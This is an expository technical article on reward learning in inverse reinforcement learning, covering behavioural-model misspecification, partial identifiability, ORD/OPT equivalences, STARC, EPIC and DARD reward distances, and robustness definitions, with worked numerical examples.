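# Robustness to misspecification in reward learning

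## What is reward learning, and how can its model of behaviour be wrong?

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that uses data about a person to try to infer what they want. It expresses this as a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen. Reward learning is needed because, for many tasks, nobody can write a good reward function by hand. For example, a driver can demonstrate good driving more easily than she can put a number on every tradeoff between speed, comfort and the distance to the next car. The data may be demonstrations like these or judgements about which of two outcomes is better, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that developers use to tune language models.

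The data don't contain the reward itself in either case. As Joar Skalse points out in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, nobody can observe a reward function directly, so every method has to assume some link between the reward and the data. RLHF, for instance, assumes that people's labels follow from the reward plus a particular kind of random noise. The assumed link will always be somewhat wrong, and a model that is wrong in this way is called misspecified. Misspecification is a minor problem, which better psychology can reduce, if a mostly accurate model of people yields a mostly accurate reward, but it threatens the whole approach if a slight error in the model can produce a large error in the reward.

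### The setting

The theory uses Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical description of repeated choice under uncertainty. An MDP has a set of states and a set of actions, both finite here, and a probability distribution over starting states. Its transition function τ gives the probability of each possible next state s' after action a in state s. The reward function R(s, a, s') assigns a number to each transition. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1.

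A policy π is a description of behaviour: for each state, a probability for each action. Its expected return J(π) is the average, over everything that chance might do, of the discounted sum

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The optimal Q-function, Q*(s, a), is the expected return of an agent that starts in s, takes action a, and acts as well as possible ever after. It satisfies a recursion,

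Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, S') + γ max_b Q*(S', b) ],

where S' is the random next state. An action is optimal in s if it maximises Q*(s, a), and a policy is optimal if it takes only optimal actions.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and computes a policy. Most of the theory of misspecification concerns inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Ng and Russell posed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to recover the reward rather than simply copy the policy because the reward is often a much more concise description of what the agent is doing.

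The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a robot that must learn to navigate a city from an expert's routes. A robot that merely copies the expert's action at each intersection can fail at one the expert never visited, whereas a robot with a reward function can still work out where to go. The inferred reward need not be true for this purpose, as long as it makes the robot navigate well.

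When the aim is instead to find out what a person wants, perhaps so that a machine can pursue it by means the person would never have tried, an error in the reward is an error in the goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, draw this distinction and focus mainly on learning preferences, where a wrong model of behaviour does the most damage.

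### Three models of behaviour

An algorithm that infers a reward from a policy needs a behavioural model, which describes how rewards produce policies. Formally, this model is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) inverts it. Most published algorithms use one of three behavioural models.

**Optimality.** The agent takes only actions that maximise Q*(s, a). This was Ng and Russell's assumption.

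**Boltzmann rationality.** The agent takes every action with some probability, and better actions with more:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b)).

The parameter β, the inverse temperature, controls how strongly the agent favours better actions. The agent chooses almost at random when β is near 0 and approaches optimality as β grows. It still makes mistakes, but serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones.

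**Maximal causal entropy (MCE).** The agent maximises its expected return plus a bonus for being unpredictable:

J_MCE(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t ( R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + α H(π(s_t)) ) ],

where H is the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice in each state, a measure of its randomness, and α > 0 is a weight. The solution has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann policy, with 1/α in place of β and a "soft" Q-function in place of Q*. The difference lies in how the agent looks ahead. A Boltzmann-rational agent rates each action as though it would act perfectly from the next step on, though it will not; the soft Q-function takes the agent's later randomness into account. Skalse and Abate offer a traveller as illustration. One route is a direct train, the other is slightly faster but has connections to miss. A perfect planner takes the connections, and someone who knows that they sometimes blunder may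 well prefer the direct train, which is roughly the kind of caution that the entropy term captures.

None of the three models describes people well. They all assume that people discount future rewards exponentially, by γ^t, but a good deal of behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, by something like 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and slowly later. They also assume that people rate an action by its expected return, though people are often sensitive to risk and will pay to avoid a gamble. Because the models either rule out mistakes or treat them as noise that shrinks as the stakes rise, they miss the systematic mistakes people make. Skalse and Abate add that researchers have measured differences between human data and data generated from the standard assumptions.

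A person who discounts hyperbolically can make a plan and later abandon it, even though their reward function has not changed. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards has a reward of 30. The person weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t). At the front door, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 and going home is worth 0, so the person buys the membership. One step later, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. Exponential discounting is the only form that rules out such reversals, and it does so whatever the discount rate. An algorithm that assumes exponential discounting therefore has to find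 some other explanation for why the person bought a membership and then did not exercise.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work, even on uncertain or suboptimal humans, assumes the human's policy is fixed over time, although a person who is still learning a task changes their behaviour as the data come in.

One could learn the behavioural model from data instead of assuming it, but Shah and colleagues ran into serious practical difficulties when they tried this in 2019. There is also a problem in principle when the learner must infer both the reward and the behavioural model from a single stream of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that, in this setting, a learner biased towards simple joint explanations always has degenerate solutions available. For example, a reward of zero fits any behaviour perfectly when paired with a "model"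 that outputs the observed policy whatever the reward. More realistic models will reduce misspecification, but we should not expect to eliminate it outside very narrow domains.

### The learner as a pair of functions

Since every IRL algorithm has this problem, it helps to have a description that covers all of them at once. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the situation to two behavioural models. The agent has a true reward R* and behaves according to g, so the data come from the policy g(R*). The algorithm assumes f. It looks for a reward that would have produced the same policy had f been correct, and returns some learned reward R_H with

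f(R_H) = g(R*).

The model is correctly specified if f and g are the same function, and misspecified otherwise. The transition function τ and the discount γ count as part of f, since both are needed to compute a policy from a reward. A mistake about how the environment works or how patient the agent is therefore counts as misspecification, as does a mistake about the agent's psychology.

A small example makes this concrete. Take an MDP with one state and three actions, in which the true reward is R* = (2, 1, 0): two for the first action, one for the second, nothing for the third. Every action leads back to the same state, so the future adds the same amount to each Q-value and cancels out of the Boltzmann formula. With β = 1 the probabilities are proportional to e², e and 1, which gives the policy

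(0.665, 0.245, 0.090).

An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 inverts this by taking logarithms. They come to about (−0.408, −1.408, −2.408), and adding 2.408 to each recovers (2, 1, 0). The policy fixes the differences between the rewards and leaves the overall level open: (12, 11, 10) would have produced exactly the same behaviour. (With a single state, MCE with α = 1 gives the same policy and the same answer.)

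The equation f(R_H) = g(R*) describes the limit of infinite data, where the algorithm has the agent's exact policy. A real algorithm has only a sample of the agent's choices. In a sample of a hundred, the third action appears about nine times, give or take three, which shifts the estimate of its log-probability by about 0.3. Such errors shrink as the sample grows, but errors from misspecification remain even with infinite data, which is why we study them in that limit.

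Suppose the agent is less noisy than the algorithm assumes, with β = 2. Its policy is then about (0.867, 0.117, 0.016), and the algorithm, still assuming β = 1, takes logarithms and infers a reward of (4, 2, 0), up to a constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general rule: for experts who maximise an entropy-regularised objective, a wrong assumption about the level of randomness only rescales the reward. This error seems mild. Suppose instead that the agent has β = 1 but consistently swaps the first two actions, taking each when it means to take the other. The policy becomes (0.245, 0.665, 0.090) and the learned reward is (1, 2, 0). A machine that maximises this reward will choose the wrong action every time, and more data would only increase the algorithm's confidence in the wrong reward.

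### What the data leave open

Even a correct model of behaviour does not fully determine the reward, as the free constant in the example shows. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues the changes to a reward function that do not affect the data, and three kinds matter here.

*Potential shaping* adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition, where Φ can be any function of the state. When the discounted rewards along a trajectory are summed, the γΦ(s') from one step cancels the −Φ(s) of the next, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ordering of policies stays the same. In the one-state example, Φ is a single number, so shaping adds the same constant to all three rewards.

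*S'-redistribution* moves reward between the possible successors of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability and the reward is 1 in both cases, changing the rewards to 0 and 2 doesn't affect the expected return of any policy. One can also give any reward to a transition that never occurs. Both kinds of change depend on τ. For example, with different transition probabilities, 0 and 2 would no longer average to 1. The one-state example has nothing to redistribute because each action has only one successor.

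*Positive scaling* multiplies the whole reward function by a positive constant. It preserves the ordering of policies but can change the behaviour that a model predicts. For example, at β = 1 the rewards (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) give different Boltzmann policies.

The ambiguity of a behavioural model f, written Am(f), is the partition of all reward functions into groups that f maps to the same policy. No algorithm based on f can distinguish two rewards in the same group, however much data it has. Skalse and Abate show that, for both Boltzmann rationality and MCE with known parameters, two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping and S'-redistribution. Whether that much ambiguity is tolerable depends on how the reward will be used, which determines which rewards can be treated as equivalent or close.

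Assuming that the agent is optimal leaves far more rewards consistent with its behaviour than the other two models do. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), recall that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* illustrates this with an extreme case, a reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal for it, so it fits whatever the agent does. One can exclude this reward by assuming that the agent takes every optimal action with some probability, since an agent with no preferences would then try all actions. But other rewards remain indistinguishable. In the one-state example, such an agent always takes the first action, which fits (2, 1, 0), (2, 0, 1) and (2, −50, 1.9) equally well. In the other two models, the noise in the agent's choices provides the missing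 information, because how often the agent takes the second-best action indicates how much worse that action is.

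## When do two reward functions count as close?

Suppose the true reward in the one-state example is (2, 1, 0), and an algorithm that assumes optimal behaviour returns (2, −50, 1.9). A machine that maximises the learned reward always takes the first action, which the person likes best. If that action is unavailable, the machine takes the third, which the person likes least. Whether the learned reward is good enough therefore depends on its use, and a claim that an algorithm learns "nearly" the right reward means little unless we define "nearly". We can sort rewards into classes and check whether the learned and true rewards fall in the same class, or we can measure a distance between them.

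### Same ordering and same optimum

The theory of misspecification mostly uses two ways of sorting reward functions. Both compare them by the policies they favour in one environment, with a fixed transition function τ and discount γ.

Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are *same-ordering equivalent* (ORD) if they rank all policies identically. If J₁ and J₂ are their expected returns, this means that J₁(π) ≥ J₁(π′) exactly when J₂(π) ≥ J₂(π′), for every pair of policies π and π′. R₁ and R₂ are *same-optimum equivalent* (OPT) if they have the same optimal policies.

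Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards give the same ordering of policies if and only if some combination of potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. The new part is that no other changes preserve the ordering. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric picture that helps to explain why.

For a policy π, write down how often it makes each transition (s, a, s'), giving a transition at time t the weight γ^t. This list of numbers is the policy's occupancy measure, η^π, and the expected return is its dot product with the reward:

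J(π) = η^π · R = Σ η^π(s, a, s') R(s, a, s').

The occupancy measures of all policies fill a polytope, the many-dimensional analogue of a polygon. With |S| states and |A| actions, it has dimension |S|(|A| − 1). In the one-state example, it is a triangle with one corner for each action. Any part of R that is perpendicular to the polytope adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it cannot affect the ranking. Shaping and redistribution are exactly the changes that add such a part. The rest of R is a vector parallel to the polytope that points towards better policies. Two such vectors rank all policies identically only if they point in the same direction, so they can differ only in length, which corresponds to positive scaling.

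OPT allows far more. R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ if and only if there is a function ψ, which assigns a number to each state, such that for every state s and action a

E[ R₂(s, a, S′) + γ ψ(S′) ] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is optimal in s under R₁. Skalse and Abate call this an *optimality-preserving transformation*. The formula is the recursion for optimal values in another form: ψ(s) is the most an agent can earn from s under R₂, and the equality condition makes sure that the same actions as before achieve it. We can choose ψ freely and then make the other actions as bad as we like, provided that they stay strictly worse than the best ones. In the one-state example, let ψ = 2/(1 − γ), the return from earning 2 at every step. The condition then reduces to R₂(a) ≤ 2, with equality for the first action only. Both (2, 1.5, 0) and (2, −50, 1.9) satisfy it.

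ORD is the stricter standard. Two rewards that order all policies the same way must have the same optimal policies, but they can share optimal policies and still order the rest differently. Under (2, 1, 0), a policy that takes the first action three quarters of the time and the third action otherwise earns 1.5 per step, and beats a policy that always takes the second action and earns 1. Under (2, 1.5, 0), these two policies tie. The two rewards are OPT-equivalent, because always taking the first action is the only optimal policy under both, but they are not ORD-equivalent.

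Skalse and Abate show that such pairs exist in every environment except one with a single state and two actions. In that environment, knowing which action is better determines the full ordering. In larger environments, the optimal policies occasionally determine it too. For example, if the first two of three actions tie for best, the third must be worse, which completes the ordering.

If an optimiser is certain to find an optimal policy, two reward functions only need to have the same optimal policies (OPT). Whether they also rank all policies the same way (ORD) matters when the optimiser stops early, when some policies later become unavailable, or when someone uses the learned reward to choose between two imperfect policies. Skalse and Abate chose these two standards because they expect them to be informative in almost any context, but they accept that a particular use may suggest another.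 If the learned reward is only the input to a calculation, two rewards can count as equivalent whenever the calculation gives the same result for both.

### Why Euclidean distance fails

Sorting reward functions into classes doesn't measure how far apart two of them are, so we also want a distance. The obvious candidate is the Euclidean distance (or L₂-distance). To compute it, we treat each reward function as a list of numbers and take the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries.

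Euclidean distance can be large between rewards that rank policies identically and small between rewards that rank them in opposite orders. The rewards (2, 1, 0) and (200, 100, 0) are about 221 apart, though they rank every policy identically. In general, R and cR give the same ranking for any positive c, but the distance between them grows without limit as c grows. The rewards (0.02, 0.01, 0) and (−0.02, −0.01, 0) are only 0.045 apart, though they rank policies in opposite orders. The same is true of εR and −εR, unless R values all policies equally, and the distance between them approaches zero as ε does. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) criticizes an earlier analysis of misspecified models by Hong and colleagues for measuring error this way.

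Rescaling both rewards to the same length first would fix these two cases, but shaping would still distort the comparison. The reward (102, 101, 100) differs from (2, 1, 0) only by a constant, yet after rescaling it is nearly the same as (1, 1, 1), under which no outcome is preferred to another.

One alternative to measuring distance is to check the learned reward on held-out data. This measures accuracy only on data like the test set, and optimising the reward will lead a machine into situations unlike that data. Another option is to train a policy on the learned reward and score the policy with the true one. Skalse and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation and makes it hard to tell whether a poor score comes from a bad reward or a bad optimiser. This method also gives theorists nothing to calculate with.

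### Bounding regret from both sides

A useful distance should be small if and only if it is safe to optimise the learned reward R_H in place of the true reward R*. Let J_H and J* be the expected returns under R_H and R*. To make "safe" precise, suppose an agent switches from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because J_H(π₂) ≥ J_H(π₁). The switch reduces the true expected return by J*(π₁) − J*(π₂). This loss depends on the units of the reward, so we divide it by the range of true returns that policies can achieve, max J* − min J*. The worst-case regret is the largest value of this ratio over all such pairs of policies.

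The policies π₁ and π₂ can be any pair. If one is optimal under the true reward and the other under the learned reward, comparing them gives the loss from full optimisation. Two mediocre policies cover the case where an optimiser starts from a mediocre policy and stops before reaching the optimum.

The candidates for a distance d are pseudometrics. Like ordinary distances, they are symmetric, never negative, and obey the triangle inequality, but they can be zero between distinct objects. We need this because we want (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) to be at distance 0. Skalse and colleagues ask for two further properties.

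A pseudometric d is **sound** if there is a positive constant U such that, for all rewards R* and R_H and all policies with J_H(π₂) ≥ J_H(π₁),

J*(π₁) − J*(π₂) ≤ U · (max J* − min J*) · d(R*, R_H).

It is **complete** if it also bounds the worst-case regret from below, which means that there is a positive constant L such that, for all R* and R_H, some pair of policies with J_H(π₂) ≥ J_H(π₁) satisfies

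J*(π₁) − J*(π₂) ≥ L · (max J* − min J*) · d(R*, R_H).

Completeness also requires distance 0 between any two *trivial* rewards, meaning rewards that give every policy the same expected return.

Soundness matters for safety because it means that a small distance guarantees a small worst-case regret. Completeness matters because soundness alone would allow a useless distance function, such as one that assigns a distance of 1 to every pair of different rewards. Completeness rules this out by allowing a large distance only where some pair of policies incurs a large regret.

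Any two pseudometrics d₁ and d₂ that are each sound and complete agree up to constant factors, a relation called bilipschitz equivalence. Let W be the worst-case regret between two rewards. Because d₁ is complete, L₁d₁ ≤ W, and because d₂ is sound, W ≤ U₂d₂. So d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁)d₂, and exchanging d₁ and d₂ gives a bound in the other direction. (When R* is trivial, W involves a division by zero. One can then swap the two rewards, since distances are symmetric, and if both rewards are trivial, both distances are 0.) The constants depend on the environment and the two pseudometrics, but not on the pair of rewards.

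### Building the STARC distance

Skalse and colleagues constructed a family of pseudometrics called STARC ("standardised reward comparison") that have both properties. They first remove from each reward function everything that cannot affect the ordering of policies, then measure the distance between the results.

The first step, canonicalisation, replaces each reward R with a standard representative c(R) of all the rewards that differ from R by shaping and redistribution. The map c has to be linear. In Skalse and Abate's standard version, c(R) is the reward in this set with the smallest Euclidean length. In the one-state example, where shaping only adds a constant, that is the reward whose values sum to zero, so (2, 1, 0) becomes (1, 0, −1).

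The second step, normalisation, divides c(R) by its length, which removes scale. The reward (1, 0, −1) has length √2 and becomes (0.707, 0, −0.707). If R is trivial, c(R) is zero and this step leaves it at zero.

*Measure.* The distance is half the Euclidean distance between the two results. Halving it keeps the number between 0 and 1.

After the second step, every nontrivial reward lies on a sphere of radius 1 (a circle, in the one-state example), so the distance depends only on the angle θ between the two canonicalised rewards. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2cos θ, which equals 4 sin²(θ/2). Half its square root is

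d(R₁, R₂) = sin(θ/2).

A distance of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees. Two rewards at right angles are 0.71 apart, and two exactly opposed rewards are 1 apart. A trivial reward has no angle because it is at the centre of the sphere, at distance 0.5 from every nontrivial reward.

Other members of the family use a different canonicalisation, a different measure of length, or a different final distance. The shortest representative is hard to compute in large environments. A cheaper choice, which Skalse and colleagues call value-adjusted levelling (VAL), fixes any policy π and uses its value function V^π(s), the expected return from state s onwards, as the shaping potential:

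c(R)(s, a, s') = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γ V^π(S′) ].

One can estimate VAL by running the environment, without knowing τ explicitly. In the one-state example, VAL also turns (2, 1, 0) into (1, 0, −1) if the policy picks actions at random, but gives (0, −1, −2) if the policy always takes the first action. The distance between (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1.5, 0) is 0.14 with the random policy and 0.11 with the other, which illustrates what "equal up to constant factors" means.

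The proof that these distances are sound starts from the fact that two rewards which differ by at most x on every transition give each policy returns that differ by at most x(1 + γ + γ² + …) = x/(1 − γ). Call this bound B, and suppose the learned reward does not rate π₁ above π₂. We can split the true loss into three parts:

[J*(π₁) − J_H(π₁)] + [J_H(π₁) − J_H(π₂)] + [J_H(π₂) − J*(π₂)].

The first and last parts are each at most B, and the middle part is at most 0, so the loss is at most 2B. Applying this bound to the standardised rewards and converting back to the original scale proves soundness.

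To prove completeness, Skalse and colleagues return to the polytope of occupancy measures, which contains a small ball. If the two rewards point in different directions, the learned return is constant along some line segment through the ball's centre while the true return changes. The policies at the two ends of that segment therefore have the same learned return, but the difference in their true return grows with the angle between the rewards.

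The table shows the standard distance between the true reward, (2, 1, 0), and several learned rewards. The last column gives the loss from always taking the action with the highest learned reward. Both losses are fractions of the achievable range.

| Learned reward | Same ordering (ORD)? | Same optimum (OPT)? | STARC distance | Worst-case regret | Loss after full optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
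| (4, 2, 0) | yes | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1.5, 0) | no | yes | 0.14 | 25% | 0 |
| (1, 2, 0) | no | no | 0.50 | 75% | 50% |
| (2, −50, 1.9) | no | yes | 0.71 | 99.9% | 0 |
| (0, 1, 2) | no | no | 1 | 100% | 100% |

In the second row, the canonicalised rewards are (1, 0, −1) and (0.83, 0.33, −1.17). The cosine of the angle between them is 0.961, so the angle is about 16 degrees and the distance is sin(8°), or 0.14. The regret calculation compares the mixed policy π₁ = (0.75, 0, 0.25) with π₂, which always takes the second action. The learned reward is 1.5 per step for both, so optimising it does not rule out a switch from π₁ to π₂. That switch lowers the true reward from 1.5 to 1 per step. The achievable range is 2, so the loss is 25% of that range.

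No other pair of policies gives a larger loss. Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities of the first two actions under the old policy minus their probabilities under the new one. The true loss per step from switching is 2x₁ + x₂, or (2x₁ + 1.5x₂) − 0.5x₂. The bracketed term is the loss in learned reward, which cannot be positive if the machine would switch. Since x₂ is at least −1, the true loss is at most 0.5, a quarter of the range.

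Suppose the true rewards for three actions are (2, 1, 0). An agent that fully optimises (2, 1.5, 0) takes the first action and loses nothing. An agent that fully optimises (2, −50, 1.9) also takes the first action and loses nothing, even though these rewards are farther from the true ones than (1, 2, 0), which swaps the first two. An agent that optimises (1, 2, 0) takes the second action and loses 1 unit of true reward, half the range between the best and worst actions.

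### EPIC and DARD

STARC had two predecessors. Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) in 2020, and Wulfe and colleagues proposed DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) in 2022. Like STARC, both canonicalise the rewards, normalise them and measure the distance between them. Both compute this distance as √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two canonicalised rewards over random transitions. For EPIC, ρ is the cosine of the angle θ between the canonicalised rewards, with each transition weighted by its probability, so EPIC also equals sin(θ/2). In the one-state example, with uniform sampling of actions, both older distances equal the STARC distance. They differ in larger environments because they canonicalise rewards differently.

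EPIC replaces R(s, a, s') by

R(s, a, s') + E[ γR(s', A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ],

where S, S′ and A are independent random draws from distributions that the user chooses. This removes potential shaping. It leaves S'-redistribution in place, because redistribution depends on τ and EPIC makes no use of τ.

Independence from the environment is EPIC's main attraction. Someone who compares two rewards before knowing where a machine will use them cannot compute a STARC distance at all. EPIC also comes with a guarantee that holds in every environment with the same constant. Gleave and colleagues proved it for optimal policies, and Skalse and colleagues extended it to all pairs. If J_H(π₂) ≥ J_H(π₁), then

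J*(π₁) − J*(π₂) ≤ U · ‖R*‖ · d_EPIC(R*, R_H),

where ‖R*‖ is the Euclidean length of the true reward.

The dispute is over the length ‖R*‖. Soundness compares the loss with the range of achievable returns, and ‖R*‖ can be enormous when that range is tiny. For example, two rewards can be exact opposites on every transition that can happen but share a reward of a million for one transition that never happens. The EPIC distance between them is almost 0, because the shared million dominates the correlation, yet a machine that optimises one does as badly as possible on the other. The bound above still holds, but because ‖R*‖ is at least a million, it doesn't rule out any achievable loss. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is unsound in this way in every environment.

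Not knowing τ could excuse this failure of EPIC, since in some other environment the rare transition does happen and the shared million would make the two rewards agree, but it doesn't excuse EPIC's failure of completeness. For example, two rewards could be zero except when the agent takes one particular action in one state and either stays put or moves to a second state. The first reward gives 1 for staying and 0.1 for moving, and the other gives the reverse. In any environment, a policy's return is a positive multiple of how often it takes that action in that state, unless the action always leads to a third state, in which case both rewards are trivial. The two rewards therefore rank all policies identically in every environment, yet their EPIC distance is positive.

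DARD brings in the environment's dynamics. Its canonicalised reward is

R(s, a, s') + E[ γR(s', A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″) ],

where S′ now follows τ from s, and S″ follows τ from s'. The case for it is that a comparison that uses known dynamics can be tighter than one that has to allow for any dynamics. But Wulfe and colleagues derived no regret bound, and the formula has some odd features. Its last term involves R(S′, A, S″), where S′ is a successor of s while S″ is a successor of s', and that combination may be impossible. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three states in a fixed cycle, where the agent's actions have no effect on its movement. Two rewards are zero on all the transitions that occur and differ only on transitions that cannot. Every policy earns zero under both, and still the DARD distance between them is positive, so DARD is not complete. Whether it is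 sound remains open in their account. They also point out that applying DARD's canonicalisation twice can give a different result from applying it once, and that the canonicalised reward may not even have the same ordering of policies as the original.

All of these criticisms of EPIC and DARD come from the STARC paper, which proposes a rival to both. This is less worrying for EPIC, because Adam Gleave, the EPIC paper's first author, also co-wrote the STARC paper. The counterexamples are also simple enough to check by hand.

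### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues also tested the distances on random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount of 0.95. They generated pairs of random rewards and interpolated 16 steps between the rewards in each pair, so that some comparisons would be between similar rewards. This gave 49,152 comparisons. For each comparison, they computed the loss from optimising one reward and scoring the result by the other, as a fraction of the achievable range, then did the same in reverse and averaged the two losses. They then measured how well each distance correlated with this average, for more than 200 combinations of canonicalisation, normalisation and final distance.

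| Canonicalisation | Euclidean length and distance | Best choice of norms | Worst choice of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 | −0.048 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 | 0.052 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
| VAL, shaping only | 0.782 | 0.876 | −0.044 |
| VAL (a STARC distance) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

(The norms are the measures of length in the normalising and measuring steps. The table leaves out combinations that skip normalisation, which do badly with every canonicalisation except none, and poorly even there. For VAL the correlation then falls below 0.2.)

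With Euclidean norms, the STARC distance is clearly ahead. With the best choice of norms, its lead over DARD almost disappears, and the highest-scoring version removes shaping but not redistribution. This version weights each transition by its probability in the final measurement, which sets impossible transitions to zero, and Skalse and colleagues suggest that such weighting partly removes redistribution. STARC's result is more impressive when the norms are chosen badly (last column). VAL still gives a correlation of 0.707, while the others give close to zero.

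The experiment is only loosely connected to the theorems, though. It measures the loss from full optimisation, whereas the theorems concern the worst case over all pairs of policies. As we saw, (2, −50, 1.9) is far from (2, 1, 0) but causes no loss under full optimisation, so even an ideal measure of worst-case regret would not correlate perfectly with the loss in this test. The experiment also omits the shortest-representative canonicalisation, which took too much compute, so it does not test the version of STARC that Skalse and Abate use in their theorems. And the 49,152 comparisons come from only 192 environments and about 3,000 independent pairs of rewards, so the effective sample is decent but much smaller than 49,152.

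A second experiment used Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous states and actions, where the distance can only be estimated by sampling. Skalse and colleagues compared the task's own reward with four others. On a scale without the final halving, where the maximum is 2, they estimated 0.90 for a shaped version of the same reward, 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward, and 1.71 for the negated reward. The order is right, but the exact distances to the shaped and negated rewards are 0 and 2. Skalse and colleagues suspect that their estimator turns all noise into extra distance, which would explain the overestimate for the shaped reward but not the underestimate for the negated one. Noise that moves every estimate towards 1.41, the distance between rewards at right angles, would explain both. A sampled STARC distance can rank learned rewards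 in a continuous environment, but it isn't accurate enough to show whether a particular reward is within 0.1 of the true one.

### What each kind of answer hides

Sorting reward functions into classes hides the size of a mistake. If the true reward is (2, 1, 0), ORD rejects both (2, 1.001, 0) and (0, 1, 2), though the worst-case regret is 0.05% of the range for the first and 100% for the second. OPT can be equally harsh. If the true reward is (2, 1.999, 0) and the learner swaps the first two numbers, OPT rejects the result because the optimal policy changes, though the machine loses only 0.05% of the range. In other cases OPT is lenient, since it accepts (2, −50, 1.9) and ignores what happens if optimisation falls short.

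A distance between reward functions measures the size of the error but not its kind. At the same distance of 0.71, one reward is harmless under full optimisation and others are disastrous. The distance describes the worst pair of policies, which an actual optimiser may never come near. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong, and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

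The theorems guarantee that the constants U and L exist in each environment, but not that they are near 1. Suppose each day is ordinary with probability 0.999 and an emergency with probability 0.001, whatever the agent does. Each day the agent chooses between two actions, and the right choice is worth 1 on an ordinary day and 100 in an emergency. Suppose also that the learned reward is correct for emergencies but reversed for ordinary days. The standard STARC distance between the learned reward and the true one is only 0.01, because the emergency reward is 100 times larger and the distance does not depend on how rarely emergencies occur. Yet a machine that optimises the learned reward chooses wrongly on 999 days out of 1,000 and loses 91% of the achievable range. Soundness still holds, but with a constant U of at least 100. A bound on the distance is therefore of little use for judging regret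 unless the constants are known for the environment in question.

ORD, OPT and STARC are each defined for a single τ and a single γ. Two rewards at distance 0 in one environment can rank policies differently in another, because shaping and redistribution depend on these parameters. Skalse and Abate define a stricter equivalence, which requires two rewards to rank all probability distributions over trajectories from a given starting state the same way, including those no environment could produce. Only potential shaping and positive scaling preserve this equivalence. It guarantees the same ordering of policies under every τ, though still at a fixed γ. None of the three standard behavioural models provides enough information to guarantee it.

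## What does it mean for a reward-learning model to be robust to misspecification?

When an algorithm assumes f but the agent follows g, the learned reward R_H satisfies f(R_H) = g(R*), where R* is the true reward. The wrong model does no harm if every such R_H is close to R*. Closeness can mean that the two rewards fall in the same class of a partition or that the distance between them is small, and each meaning gives a definition of robustness. Skalse and Abate published the partition definition in 2023 and the distance definition in 2024.

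### The two definitions

Let P be a partition of the reward functions, such as ORD or OPT. Let d be a pseudometric, such as a STARC distance, and let ε ≥ 0. Both definitions have four conditions. In the first row of the table, R₂ is the true reward and R₁ is the learned one.

| Condition | f is P-robust to misspecification with g if | f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if |
|---|---|---|
| Core guarantee | f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies that R₁ and R₂ are in the same class of P | f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε |
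| No impossible data | for every R₂ there is an R₁ with f(R₁) = g(R₂) | the same |
| Adequacy | f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies that R₁ and R₂ are in the same class of P | f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε |
| Genuine error | f ≠ g | the same |

Each condition must hold for all reward functions, so a single pair of reward functions that violates it makes it fail. In the earlier environment with one state and three actions, suppose that f is Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. If the agent actually has β = 2, this only doubles the learned reward, so f is ORD-robust to this error and 0-robust under the STARC distance.

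Now suppose the agent has β = 1 but swaps the first two actions. The swap makes no difference when the true reward is (1, 1, 0), but when it is (1, −1, 0), the algorithm returns the exact opposite, (−1, 1, 0), which is at distance 1 from the true reward. So f is not ε-robust to this error for any ε below 1, and at ε = 1 the guarantee is trivial because no STARC distance exceeds 1.

Under either definition, the data can be any kind of object, such as a policy or a ranking of trajectories, as long as the functions f and g both return the same kind.

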